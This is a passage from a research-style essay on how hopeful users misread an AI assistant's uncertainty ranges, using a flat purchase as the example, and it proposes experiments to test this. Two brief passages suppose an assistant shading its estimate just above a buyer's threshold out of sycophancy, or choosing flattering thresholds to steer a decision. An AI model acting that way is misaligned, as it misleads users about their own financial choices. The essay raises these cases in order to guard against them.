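Here a is the buyer's degree of caution, from 0 to 1. The flat's value is 6 × (1 − a), so the buyer chooses it over the 4% investment whenever a is less than one third. The evidence does not determine a, and a buyer who already wants the flat can pick a low value and call it a reasonable attitude to risk. Leaving out the central estimate therefore still allows wishful thinking, and may allow more of it.

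The IPCC partly solves this by attaching a level of confidence to many of its probability statements, based on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. The assistant could likewise write, "My best estimate is 3%, but I have low confidence in it because I found only two similar flats." The buyer then has a central figure and knows that new information could change it a lot. Some buyers may feel free to ignore an estimate given with low confidence, as some of Holstein and colleagues' participants seem to have done when they learned that the AI was highly uncertain.

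### When should an assistant decline to give a centre?

A wide range alone doesn't justify leaving out a best estimate. An assistant whose 90% range for a return runs from −20% to 26% may still have good grounds for thinking that the return is as likely to be above 3% as below it. The assistant also shouldn't leave out the estimate just because someone might later say it was wrong.

The assistant should decline to give a best estimate when the centre of its range depends mostly on an arbitrary choice between methods. It could check by estimating a flat's return separately from local rents, recent sales of similar flats and past returns in the city. If these methods give 2.5%, 3% and 3.4%, then 3% is a reasonable best estimate. If they give −2%, 3% and 9%, and the assistant has no reason to trust one more than the others, it should report all three and explain which assumption leads to each.

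The assistant should also avoid giving a single best estimate when the answer depends on what the user decides to do. If the flat would return about 2% with a letting agent and 4.5% if the owner did all the work, the average describes neither choice. If the user has not said where the flat is or what it costs, the assistant should ask before estimating anything.

When the assistant declines to give a best estimate, it should say that it has none and explain why. Otherwise many readers will assume that its best estimate is the middle of the range, and a reader who wants the flat may assume something higher.

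## Does it help to say what would change the decision?

A buyer who knows that the best estimate is 3% still has to compare it with what the money could earn elsewhere. An assistant can make that comparison by stating its estimate alongside the buyer's threshold for buying. It might write, "You said you would buy only for an expected return above 4%. I expect about 3%, and the chance of more than 4% is about 39%." The buyer can still hope for 8%, but has to disagree with the assistant's estimate to justify buying.

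Most of the evidence on answers that say what would change the decision comes from weather forecasting and medicine. One chatbot trial tested the related idea of prompting people to reflect before they decide.

### Two decision rules

The assistant can work out the chance of beating any threshold t from the distribution it already has, with its centre of 3% and standard deviation of about 3.65 points:

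chance of a return above t = 1 − Φ((t − 3) / 3.65)

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. The chance of beating 1% is about 71%, compared with about 39% for 4% and about 9% for 8%.

A buyer who cares only about the average return doesn't need these probabilities, because 3% is less than 4%. The 39% could even mislead them. One flat might have a 60% chance of returning 2% and a 40% chance of returning 8%, while another has a 60% chance of returning 3% and a 40% chance of returning 5%. Both have a 40% chance of beating the other investment's 4%, but only the first is worth buying, because it returns 4.4% on average and the second returns 3.8%.

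The probability matters more when success and failure have fixed payoffs. If p is the chance of success, acting is worthwhile on average when

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss

which rearranges to

p > loss / (gain + loss)

Suppose the buyer would gain £7,000 by refinancing if the return is above 4%, but would otherwise have to sell at a loss of £3,000. The threshold for buying is then a 30% chance of a return above 4% (3,000 / 10,000). A 39% chance justifies buying, even though the plan will probably fail. If the gain were £3,000 and the loss £7,000, the threshold would be 70%.

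Weather researchers use a version of this rule for precautions such as salting roads. If salting costs C and prevents a loss of L on an icy night, the town saves L − C by salting when it freezes and loses C by salting when it does not. The threshold is therefore C / L. If salting costs £1,000 and prevents £5,000 of damage, the town should salt whenever the chance of ice is above 20%.

When the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, its width usually doesn't matter. If the other investment paid 10%, even a buyer who settled on 9%, the top of the assistant's range, would leave the money where it was. The assistant could say that no figure in its range would change the decision.

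The exception is when a precaution is worth taking even though the disaster is unlikely. A 90% range for a river's peak may lie entirely below the top of a flood wall and still leave a 5% chance of a flood. If £200 of sandbags would prevent £20,000 of damage, they are worth using when the chance of a flood is above 1%, so the homeowner should put them out.

With a threshold, the assistant can also explain what would have to change. If the flat's yearly income after costs stayed the same, the price would have to fall by a quarter to raise the return from 3% to 4%. A 5% discount would raise it only to about 3.2%. A buyer can use this in negotiations, but can't work out a good price from "between −3% and 9%".

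These probabilities depend on the assistant's calibration, some more than others. If its 90% ranges contain the truth 75% of the time, the correct standard deviation for the flat is about 5.2 points. The chance of beating 4% then rises from 39% to 42%, but the chance of beating 8% roughly doubles, from 9% to 17%. An overconfident assistant is therefore more reliable about thresholds near its best estimate than about those near the ends of its range.

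### Why coverage is not enough

Developers can use conformal prediction to correct a model's ranges, and also to produce sets of categories. A doctor who sends such a system a photograph of a skin condition might get back a short list of diagnoses, with a guarantee that, on average, 95% of its lists contain the right one.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined how a person can use such a list, called a conformal set, in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. Someone who knows nothing relevant that the model does not can decide from a calibrated probability by acting if it is above the threshold. A conformal set doesn't show which of its members are more likely, and Hullman and colleagues could not identify a single best way to use it for someone who wants the best average outcome.

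They describe several strategies that people might follow. Applied to the flat's range, three of these lead to very different estimates.

| What the reader does with "between −3% and 9%" | Estimate | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Treats every value in the range as equally likely | 3% | Keep the other investment |
| Plans for the worst value in the range | −3% | Keep the other investment |
| Uses the range to check a prior expectation of 8% | 6.7% | Buy the flat |

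The third reader expected 8%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Given only the assistant's range, this reader follows a formula in the paper, keeping the shape of the prior inside the range, scaling it to hold 90% of the probability, and leaving the other 10% outside. Given the assistant's full distribution, the same reader reached 6.0% by Bayes' rule. Wishful thinking affects neither estimate, but the one based on the range alone stays closer to what the reader first expected.

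Some people use sets this way. Hullman and colleagues cite an image-labelling study in which participants said they chose a label themselves and then checked whether the AI's set included it. Planning for the worst is also mathematically justified for people who mainly want to limit how badly things can go, an approach that may suit some medical decisions better than a purchase.

The simple threshold rule is less reliable when the buyer knows something relevant that the assistant doesn't. If the buyer has noticed that the roof needs replacing, for example, the assistant's 39% may be well calibrated across flats in general but too high for this one. The buyer should mention the roof before relying on the number. Hullman and colleagues don't dismiss conformal sets, which can help busy experts by narrowing the possibilities they need to consider.

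### Lessons from weather forecasts

In 2025 an Indian government programme sent 38 million farmers weekly forecasts of when the monsoon rains would arrive in their area. Farmers who plant after a false start to the rains may lose their crops. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the forecasts combined AI weather models with a statistical model of past seasons.

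The forecasters could not tell each farmer what to do because they did not know the farmer's circumstances. A 30% chance of a false start may be too risky for a family that lives entirely off its land, but acceptable to one with another income. A message that only said the rains were not expected within two weeks would not serve both. Aitken and colleagues prove that people do better with a well-calibrated probability than with a yes-or-no message made from it. People can apply their own threshold to the probability, which they could not recover from a yes or no.

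The proof assumes that people understand the forecast. Aitken and colleagues make the same assumption when they argue that a forecast's usefulness can be judged by whether farmers change their decisions. Profits are a poor guide to usefulness, since a cautious farmer may sensibly accept a lower expected yield for seeds that survive a drought. Selective reading would undermine this test, because a buyer who takes "39%" as encouragement and buys the flat has changed a decision without improving it.

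Experiments suggest that ordinary people can use such probabilities. In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information* (Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, 2006), participants played the manager of a company that salts a town's roads. According to LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), they made better decisions when the forecast temperature came with the chance of freezing than when it came alone. A range around the forecast, with the probability that the temperature would fall inside it, also helped.

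Later work had similar results. According to Grantome's summary of a project on weather forecasts, people understood both the probability of crossing a threshold and ranges such as an 80% chance of a low between 28 and 32 degrees Fahrenheit. So either is better than a single figure, but these findings do not show that a threshold probability is better than a range with a stated probability. In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, Grounds found that more numerate people made better decisions about salting roads.

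*The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* reports that participants who received only a recommendation, which applied the threshold for them, did no better than those who received only a forecast temperature. In its three experiments, participants decided whether to salt on each of 120 simulated nights. Salting cost money, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a much larger penalty.

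People often don't follow real warnings either. LeClerc notes that 40% of residents did not comply with mandatory evacuation orders for Hurricane Ike in 2008, though some may have had reasons no forecast could address, such as having nowhere to go. This is a reason for an assistant to give the probability as well as advice like "don't buy the flat".

Probabilities helped less when people needed to act on a small risk. LeClerc describes an earlier road-salting study in which participants did not benefit from knowing the chance of freezing when it was low but still high enough to justify salting. They may have thought a low number meant they could ignore the danger. An assistant could give the threshold with the probability, such as "The chance of a flood is only 15%, but at these costs sandbags are worthwhile above 1%." The experiments described here did not test that wording.

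These studies compared kinds of forecast but did not vary how much people wanted a particular outcome. A manager might hope for a warm night to save on salt, but that wish is weak compared with a buyer's attachment to a flat. None of the road-salting experiments involved an AI assistant.

### Can wishes distort an exact probability?

An exact probability removes the need to guess how likelihood is spread within a range, but people still have to judge how large the number is. Strueder, Park and colleagues studied this in *Predecisional Distortion of Risk Information Seen in Icon Arrays*, using medical treatments that carried a 3% or a 6% risk of death. People saw the 6% risk as worse, relative to the 3% risk, when it belonged to the treatment they liked less.

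Strueder and colleagues also showed the risks as icon arrays, which are grids of small figures with the people affected in colour. The arrays did not significantly reduce the distortion, and a further study found the same pattern. This seriously weakens the idea that better displays will prevent selective reading, because an icon array shows the number unambiguously.

Wording can change how large a probability seems, even to experts. LeClerc describes research in which clinicians judged a psychiatric patient more likely to become violent when they read that 10 out of 100 similar patients would become violent than when they read that he had a 10% chance. Readers can also misunderstand what a probability refers to. Someone could take a "30% chance of rain" to mean rain for 30% of the day, and a buyer might think the flat will beat 4% in 39% of years.

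A threshold may protect against some of this. If a buyer has decided to buy only when the chance of success is above 50%, 39% is too low whether it feels like "nearly even" or "probably not". Participants in Strueder and colleagues' research judged how risky a treatment seemed, which leaves more room for feeling than comparing two numbers does. But the comparison helps only if the buyer doesn't change the threshold.

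### Moving the threshold

A buyer who can't dispute the 3% estimate may dispute the 4% threshold instead. They may reason that the other investment might return less than promised, perhaps only 2.5% after tax. The flat then has about a 55% chance of beating it, and the buyer goes ahead without having misread anything the assistant wrote. Other buyers may decide they only want to avoid losing money, and the flat has a 79% chance of meeting that goal.

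Some of these changes could be reasonable. Tax matters, and a buyer may only realise how much they dislike losses after learning that the chance of one is 21%. But Hsee's idea of elastic justification applies to thresholds as well as estimates. Buyers can usually find a respectable reason to move the threshold in the direction they want, and they may never look for a reason to move it the other way.

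People can also change which part of the forecast they use. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) examines AI forecasts of experimental results, each with a mean and a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Ranking the options by the 90th percentile instead of the mean would replace between 21.2% and 39.6% of those in the top tenth. There can be good reasons to favour options with a large possible upside, although a high 90th percentile may also reflect a noisy experiment. A funder who chooses the ranking rule after seeing the forecasts can pick the one that helps a project they already favour.

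The obvious remedy is to ask the buyer for the threshold before giving an estimate. The assistant could ask, "What else would you do with the money, and what would that earn after tax?" It can then report its best estimate, the range and the chance of beating the buyer's figure. If the buyer later proposes a lower threshold, the assistant can show the results for both and ask what has changed.

One way to judge a revision is to ask whether the buyer would have made it after a more welcome estimate. If the assistant had expected a return of 5%, would the buyer still have remembered the tax on the other investment? If not, the tax is probably an excuse, even if the calculation is correct. The buyer should at least check whether they also left out the tax on the rent.

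The evidence for asking first is indirect because it comes from a game about sharing money. Haisley and Weber found that self-serving views of ambiguity disappeared when they held people to attitudes recorded before there was a motive to change them. Asking buyers for a threshold before they see the estimate prevents them from adjusting it in response, but someone who already wants the flat may give a low threshold from the start. It would be better to settle the threshold before viewing any flats, when the buyer has no favourite.

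Revealing the threshold could also bias the estimate. A sycophantic assistant that knows the buyer loves the flat and needs a 4% return might give an estimate just above 4%. Developers could reduce this risk by having the model estimate the return without seeing the threshold, and comparing the two afterwards.

### Does prompting people to reflect help?

Asking for a threshold is a narrow way of making people think before they decide. In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which studies behaviour and public policy, tested a broader one with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes how participants answered questions designed to reveal common biases. One group had no AI. A second could consult a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. A fourth also had to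 send a message, but their chatbot was told to ask questions that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers.

The most relevant task concerned a taxi driver choosing between two routes to the airport. Drivers arrived late 15% of the time on one and 11% on the other. Participants imagined taking the better route and either arriving on time or getting stuck behind a truck. Without AI, the proportion who would take the worse route next time was 32 percentage points higher after getting stuck than after arriving on time. Among those who had to consult the ordinary chatbot, the difference was 10 points. The reflective chatbot did not significantly reduce the 32-point difference.

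Other tasks gave similar results. People who had already paid a large fee for an inferior meeting room were 29 points more likely to keep it without AI, and 16 points more likely with the ordinary chatbot. A random number shown beforehand shifted the typical estimate of daily births in the US by about 24,000 without AI and about 2,000 with the ordinary chatbot. The reflective chatbot had no significant effect on either bias.

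The reflective chatbot had only one significant effect, which was on a moral dilemma. People usually find it more acceptable to divert a runaway train towards one person than to push someone in front of it, even if both acts save five lives. The chatbot narrowed the gap between these judgments by about 14 points, perhaps by leading people to notice what the two cases had in common.

Advice was not always better than reflection. In a task about magazine subscriptions, the ordinary chatbot increased the influence of a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar one look attractive. It sometimes identified the decoy but still recommended the option the decoy was meant to promote.

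Open-ended questions may have had little effect because they let people return to the thoughts that had misled them. The reflective chatbot's instructions suggested asking, "What does your own experience tell you about this?" A driver who has just spent an hour behind a truck might answer that the better route is terrible, and a hopeful buyer might remember the colleague who did well from renting out property. Asking what the other investment pays seems less likely to prompt such answers. However, the trial did not compare different questions, and none of its tasks used a range or a decision threshold.

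The results are also uncertain because many people dropped out. In the group without AI, 94% finished and paid attention, compared with 65% of those with the reflective chatbot. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, the dropouts could greatly weaken or reverse some of the effects. In two later tasks without AI, the groups did not differ significantly, so there was no sign that earlier help had taught people to avoid the biases on their own.

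### Who chooses the threshold?

An assistant often doesn't know what is at stake for the user. It may not know about the other investment, or that the buyer hopes to live in the flat one day and would accept a lower return. Aitken and colleagues dealt with this by giving farmers probabilities and leaving the decision to them. An assistant can do the same, but it can also ask the user what is at stake, which forecasters can't do when they send a forecast to millions of people.

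Answering questions takes time, and people may give up. The typical participant in BIT's trial took about ten minutes with either compulsory chatbot, compared with six minutes without AI. But 30% of those who had to use the ordinary chatbot also failed to finish, so most of the dropout probably came from having to chat and wait for replies, not from the reflective questions. A single question about the alternative would be much less of a burden. It is worth asking when the stakes are high, as when someone is buying a flat, but not for minor decisions such as whether to take an umbrella.

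If the user declines to answer, the assistant has to choose a threshold itself, which lets it steer the decision. "The flat has a 71% chance of returning more than 1%" sounds encouraging, while "the flat has only a 9% chance of returning more than 8%" sounds like a warning. Both are true, and a seller's assistant could use the first for the same reason that people palter (mislead with true statements) in negotiations.

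The assistant can limit this by giving the chances for several thresholds, chosen without regard to what it wants the user to do. For the flat, it could report a 79% chance of not losing money, a 39% chance of beating an investment that pays 4%, and a 9% chance of the 8% return the user mentioned. A hopeful buyer may still remember only the 79%, so the assistant should add that avoiding a loss is not enough, and that the flat's expected return would need to at least match what the money could earn elsewhere.

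## How could selective reading of AI answers be tested?

Stating a best estimate or a threshold may make it harder for a buyer to settle on 8%. To test this, researchers would need people who read the same answer while hoping for opposite outcomes. They can create those hopes by randomly assigning some people to be paid more if a number turns out high and others to be paid more if it turns out low, since they can't randomly assign who wants a flat.

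In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed 145 students at Oxford charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price between £4,000 and £16,000. "Farmers" earned more if the price was high, "bakers" earned more if it was low, and both could earn a bonus for accuracy. On average, farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did, a difference of about 4% of the £12,000 range. The money at stake is the best explanation, because both groups saw the same charts and the price of wheat had no bearing on anyone's self-image.

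The experiment described below would keep Mayraz's opposing stakes but replace the charts these students read with an AI assistant's answer about a flat.

### Same flat, opposite hopes

Participants would first guess the annual return on a typical rental flat, as a rough measure of their prior beliefs. A computer would then draw the return of a particular flat from the distribution in the earlier example, which has a centre of 3% and a 90% range of −3% to 9%, so that the assistant's answer is calibrated by design.

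Next, the computer would randomly assign each participant a stake. The high group would receive £2, plus 20p for each percentage point the return was above 3%, or minus 20p for each point below. The low group's gains and losses would be reversed, and a neutral group would receive a fixed £2. All three groups would earn the same on average. The neutral group would play the same role as the readers of meaningless ranks in Hagenbach and Saucet's game.

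Only then would participants read the assistant's answer, in one of four randomly assigned formats.

| Format | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
| Bare range | "There is a 90% chance that the return will be between −3% and 9%." |
| Range with centre | The same sentence, plus "My best estimate is 3%, with equal chances of more or less." |
| Threshold statement | The same sentence, plus "There is a 39% chance that the return will be above 4%, which is what the other investment pays." |
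| Scenario list | "The flat could return −1% with long empty periods, 2% with some gaps between tenants, 4% with steady letting, or 7% if local rents rise." |

The second and third formats each add one piece of information to the bare range, so researchers can tell which addition had an effect. Each scenario in the list represents a quarter of the distribution, and a reader who weights the scenarios equally gets 3%.

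### Paying for honest answers

Participants would give a single estimate and spread 100 tokens across six bins, from "below −3%" to "above 9%". A faithful reader who pictured a normal curve would place about 5, 16, 29, 29, 16 and 5 tokens. The tokens can reveal a lean that the single estimate doesn't show. For example, a reader might estimate 3% but put 20 tokens on returns above 9%.

The payment rule should make honesty the best policy. Mayraz used a logarithmic rule, and a version for bins would pay more the higher the logarithm of the share of tokens in the bin that contains the true return. If q is the probability a participant believes for each bin and p is the share they report, the bonus they expect rises with

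sum of q × ln(p)

Because the shares must add up to 1, this sum is largest when q / p is the same for every bin, which happens only when p = q. The rule needs a minimum p, as in Mayraz's version, because otherwise a participant who put no tokens in the correct bin would face an unlimited loss.

Cautious participants might still misreport their estimates. Someone in the high group already earns more if the return is high, so they may report a lower estimate than they believe in order to earn the accuracy bonus if the return is low. This hedging would hide wishful thinking. In Mayraz's study, 13 students admitted that they had not always reported their best guess, and including them reduced the gap from £452 to £390. Researchers could remove the incentive to hedge by tossing a coin at the end to decide whether to pay the stake or the accuracy bonus.

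A larger bonus may not make people less biased. One theory, by the economists Brunnermeier and Parker, holds that people balance the pleasure of hoping against the cost of being wrong, so that

gap between groups ∝ stake × variance / size of accuracy bonus

In Mayraz's theory, the size of the bonus has no effect. When Mayraz raised the maximum bonus from £1 to £5, the gap rose from £298 to £645, though the increase could easily be due to chance. The bonus is still useful because it discourages careless answers.

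The token task may also distort answers. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) studied a bias towards the middle when people are paid to report their beliefs (*Central tendency bias in belief elicitation*). Such a bias should affect the high and low groups about equally, but it could make the gap between them look smaller than it is.

### A decision and a week's delay

Participants would then choose between putting a separate sum into the flat and putting it into a safe investment. For half of them, the safe investment would pay 4%, so choosing the flat would cost one percentage point on average. For the other half, it would pay 2%, so refusing the flat would cost one point on average. The threshold statement for this second half would give the flat a 61% chance of beating 2%. If 60% of a group chose wrongly, the group's average expected loss would be 0.6 points. The test needs both rates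 because, with only the 4% alternative, a format that made everybody pessimistic about the flat would look like a success.

Some people might reasonably take a certain 2% over a risky 3%. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this ambiguity by offering two index funds, one better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. With the flat, there is no clearly correct choice for people who dislike risk, so researchers should compare the high and low groups at the same threshold and not treat every cautious choice as a mistake.

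A week later, participants would report the range they remembered and give a new estimate. This design would address two limitations listed in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), whose experiments did not pay participants for accuracy and measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation. A later follow-up is practical. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a longitudinal trial with 2,302 people in the UK in which participants discussed personal matters with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Researchers should keep the flat's true return secret until after the second survey, because people who knew the outcome might misremember what the assistant had said.

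### What each explanation predicts

The main result would be the gap between the average estimates of the high and low groups. For this comparison, everyone's estimate should be converted to a position on the same scale, from 0 at −3% to 1 at 9%, whichever end they prefer. If the high group averaged 3.3% and the low group 2.7%, their positions would be 0.525 and 0.475, a gap of 0.05.

| | Misunderstanding | Priors | Motive |
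|---|---|---|---|
| High group compared with low group | Same average estimate | Same average estimate | High group's estimate is higher |
| Neutral group | May be far from 3% | Stays near its first guesses | Falls between the other two |
| More money per percentage point | No change | No change | Gap grows |
| Adding the centre | Errors shrink in all groups | Guesses about the range's shape matter less in all groups | Gap shrinks if it depended on not knowing the shape |
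| A week later | Same errors in all groups | All groups drift back to their first guesses | High group remembers higher figures |

Misunderstandings and prior beliefs should not cause a systematic gap between the groups, because the computer assigns the stakes at random. People who habitually believe the top number, or who have always thought property was a good investment, are equally likely to end up in either group. Small differences will arise by chance, and researchers can reduce them by adjusting for participants' first guesses.

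A format works if it narrows the gap between the high and low groups without making estimates less accurate. The neutral group also helps test this. If a scenario list led both the high and low groups to estimate 5%, the gap would vanish, but everyone would be two points too optimistic compared with the assistant's 3%. Researchers should measure accuracy against that 3%, not the return the computer drew, because a good estimate can be far from a single outcome.

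The experiment could also test whether misunderstanding the range makes wishful thinking easier. After giving their estimates, participants could answer a question about what the 90% means. If the gap is larger among those who answer incorrectly, clearer wording might help, although people who misunderstand a range may also differ in other ways.

### How many people?

Suppose positions have a standard deviation of 0.25, or three percentage points of return. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the standard formula is

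people per group = 2 × 7.85 × (standard deviation / difference)²

Here 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the normal-curve values for 5% significance and 80% power. Detecting a gap of 0.05 requires 2 × 7.85 × 25, or about 392 people in each group.

Testing whether a format narrows the gap takes more people because the test compares two gaps, each with its own random error. The result depends on four averages instead of two, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4.

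| Question | Difference to detect | People per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a gap with the bare range? | 0.05 | 392 | 784 |
| Does adding the centre remove a gap of 0.05? | 0.05 | 785 | 3,140 |
| Does adding the centre halve a gap of 0.05? | 0.025 | 3,140 | 12,560 |

A study that compared all four formats would need 6,280 people in the high and low groups, plus the neutral group. A standard correction for making three comparisons with the bare range would raise the number per cell from 785 to about 1,050. Starting with the bare range alone would be sensible, because if the gap were close to zero, there would be little reason to pay for a large test of remedies. With 392 people per group, the 95% confidence interval around the gap would extend about 0.035 either way.

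Researchers could save money by asking each person about several flats. If each participant judged eight flats, and their positions on any two flats had a correlation of 0.3, the number of participants needed would fall from 785 to about 304. Mayraz also took repeated measurements, with each student making 12 predictions. However, participants who see eight similar answers may work out what the study is about, or notice that the middle of the range is always a safe choice.

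The assumed gap of 0.05 is an informed guess. Mayraz found a slightly smaller gap, 0.038 of the full price scale. The shift in Hagenbach and Saucet's game was 0.11, which a study could detect with about 80 people per group. But readers in that game were learning how intelligent they were compared with others. A few pounds may matter less to people than their relative intelligence, and much less than a home they want to buy. Mayraz also ran two sessions with half the usual stakes and found a gap of £260, compared with £495 at full stakes, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the stakes caused the difference.

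### Letting people talk to the assistant

A test with a fixed answer leaves out what happens when the user replies. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) concludes that attitudes researchers elicit from a model in isolation may not carry over to the advice it gives in natural conversations. Another set of participants, with the same three stakes, should therefore talk to a real assistant whose hidden instructions contain the flat's distribution.

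Researchers would record whether users ask again about the end of the range that pays them more, for example with "So 8% is realistic?" They would also record every range, best estimate and probability the assistant gives, to see whether its answers change. They could code the transcripts as Conlon and Schwardmann did and use the same measure of convergence, but compare people by the stake they received instead of the leaning they reported.

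Some details would need to change. Users should write their own first message, because the study partly measures whether they reveal their hopes. They should also be free to leave as soon as they hear something they like, with no reward for continuing, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann paid a $0.25 bonus to the more "engaged and on-topic" half.

The gap in final estimates would then have two parts:

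total gap = gap in the assistant's last best estimates + gap in how far readers ended up from those estimates

Suppose the high group finishes at 4.2% and the low group at 2.4%, and the assistant's last best estimates averaged 3.5% and 2.9%. Of the 1.8-point gap, 0.6 points come from the difference between the assistant's estimates and 1.2 from how far readers moved from them. This split doesn't show what caused the gap, because the wording of a conversation can influence readers without changing the assistant's best estimate. Researchers could check this by showing the transcripts to new participants with no stake. If these readers also ended up 1.8 points apart, the conversations would explain the gap. If they ended up only 0.6 points apart, the original users' wishes would probably explain the rest.

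Participants should use a new account, because an assistant that remembers months of questions about buying property could infer what a user wants to hear. Researchers at University College London have registered a separate experiment on this kind of memory, *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*. Its participants will discuss their political views with an AI interviewer and then predict future events with AI assistance. The register lists the study as in development, with an end date in September 2027.

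Researchers could also test whether people read an assistant's range differently from a human expert's by attributing the same text to one or the other, but participants may not believe the label. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, everyone who talked to an AI knew it, but only 64% of those who received advice from a person believed they were talking to one.

### Ways to get the wrong answer

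Drop-out could easily distort an effect this small. Positions run from 0 to 1, so if 5% of each group left, the missing people could in theory change the gap by 0.05 in either direction, enough to cancel the effect the study is looking for. The problem is worse when one group loses more people than another, as happened in the Behavioural Insights Team's trial of chatbots. Participants should finish the instructions and practice questions before they learn their stake, so that anyone who leaves before then does so for unrelated reasons. The live chat will still lose more people than the fixed answers, so researchers should be cautious about comparing the two.

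Another mistake is to treat political leaning as if researchers had assigned it at random. Conservatives and liberals differ in their prior beliefs as well as their wishes, so either could explain a difference in how they read warming forecasts. Randomly assigning the format of the range does not solve this, because prior beliefs may make the two groups respond differently to the same format. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that standard study designs in this field often undermine causal inference. A study of ranges on political questions could use Thaler's method of building each message around the participant's own median.

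Narrower ranges can also shrink the gap between the groups even if both read them in the same way. Suppose the high group always picks a point 52.5% of the way up a range and the low group 47.5%. With "between −3% and 9%", they end up at 3.3% and 2.7%, a gap of 0.6 points. With "between 1% and 5%", they end up at 3.1% and 2.9%, a gap of 0.2 points. If the range is narrower because the assistant has better information, wishes may also have less influence. Mayraz found a gap of £635 on the charts that students were less sure about and £269 on the others. All four formats should therefore describe the same distribution. If researchers add a narrower range with an accurately stated lower probability, they should compare gaps in percentage points of return, because dividing by the smaller width would exaggerate the gap.

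Some participants may also decide that the return is impossible to predict and name the number they would enjoy. This would look like wishful thinking even if their beliefs had not changed. Mayraz checked for this by comparing students who were more confident in their predictions with those who were less confident. If this explanation were right, the more confident students should have shown a smaller gap, but theirs was larger, at £628 compared with £276. The difference between the two gaps was only marginally significant, so a new study should repeat the check.

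### Could simulated users replace people?

Recruiting thousands of people is expensive, so researchers often use language models to simulate users. For this experiment, a preference for one answer would have to affect how simulated users read a response in the same way it affects people, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning with ten models from five developers. In one of the original studies, people gave their views on an energy law after learning which party supported it. Some expected to have to justify their party affiliation later, which moved their opinions towards their party's position. Pate and colleagues gave the models the same texts, without assigning them a personality, and compared their average answers in each condition with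 those of the human participants.

No model closely matched the human pattern. The highest correlation with human results in any study was 0.53, and most were much lower. Many models declined to answer, and only three gave enough responses in all four studies. Asking some models to explain their answers, or giving them demographic profiles in one study, did not produce the human pattern. The models were mostly small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so newer ones may do better.

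Dash and colleagues gave models personas with traits such as a political affiliation or gender and reported human-like motivated reasoning. Pate and colleagues, who mainly changed the cues that motivate people, contrast their results with that study. A model given the persona of a loyal party supporter may reproduce what it has learned about how such people answer, without responding to a new incentive as they would. The proposed experiment depends on a new incentive, so success with political personas would not be enough to justify using simulated participants.

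Realistic answers from simulated people also don't guarantee accurate estimates of a treatment's effect. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple statistical methods, but their errors about the messages' effects were twice as large, at around 9 points on a 100-point scale, where a gap of 0.05 would be 5 points. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers usually made the estimated effects less accurate.

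Random assignment may not work with simulated people. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a model fills in details about its character from everything in the conversation, including the experimental condition. Two simulated participants with the same profile might then differ in more than their stake, because the one who gains from a high return might become an experienced landlord and the one who gains from a low return a struggling tenant.

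Lin and colleagues propose checking for this with questions whose answers the condition should not affect. Suppose 60% of simulated users in the high group say they own their home, compared with 45% in the low group. The distance between the groups is

0.5 × (|0.60 − 0.45| + |0.40 − 0.55|) = 0.15

Among real people randomly assigned their stakes, it would be close to zero, apart from sampling error. Adding relevant details to each profile in advance reduced the problem in Lin and colleagues' tests, but adding less relevant ones sometimes made it worse.

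Simulated users also respond differently than people do to what an assistant tells them. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared users simulated by open models with people who had decided whether to rely on an AI's partial answer or look up the information themselves. People relied on strongly worded answers about college mathematics 90% of the time, but on weakly worded ones only 15% of the time. Across all subjects and wordings, the best simulated users' reliance rates differed from people's by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

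In the live chat, simulated users would have to push back as real users do. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) studied real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator built on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. A simulated buyer like this might talk itself out of buying the flat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reacted to challenges and endorsements more as real users did, but pushed back far more often than real users overall.

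Problems like these are common in customer service simulations. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people and finds the simulators too cooperative and too alike. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a study with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and found that simulated users were especially poor substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

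Researchers could still use simulated users to test the software and find confusing instructions before recruiting anyone. They can also study the assistant's replies without simulating a person, by sending it fixed messages. For example, they could follow the range of −3% to 9% with "So 8% is realistic?" in 500 conversations and "So −2% is realistic?" in another 500. Both figures are five points from the centre, so the assistant should give about a 9% chance of a return of 8% or higher in the first set, and about a 9% chance of −2% or lower in the second.
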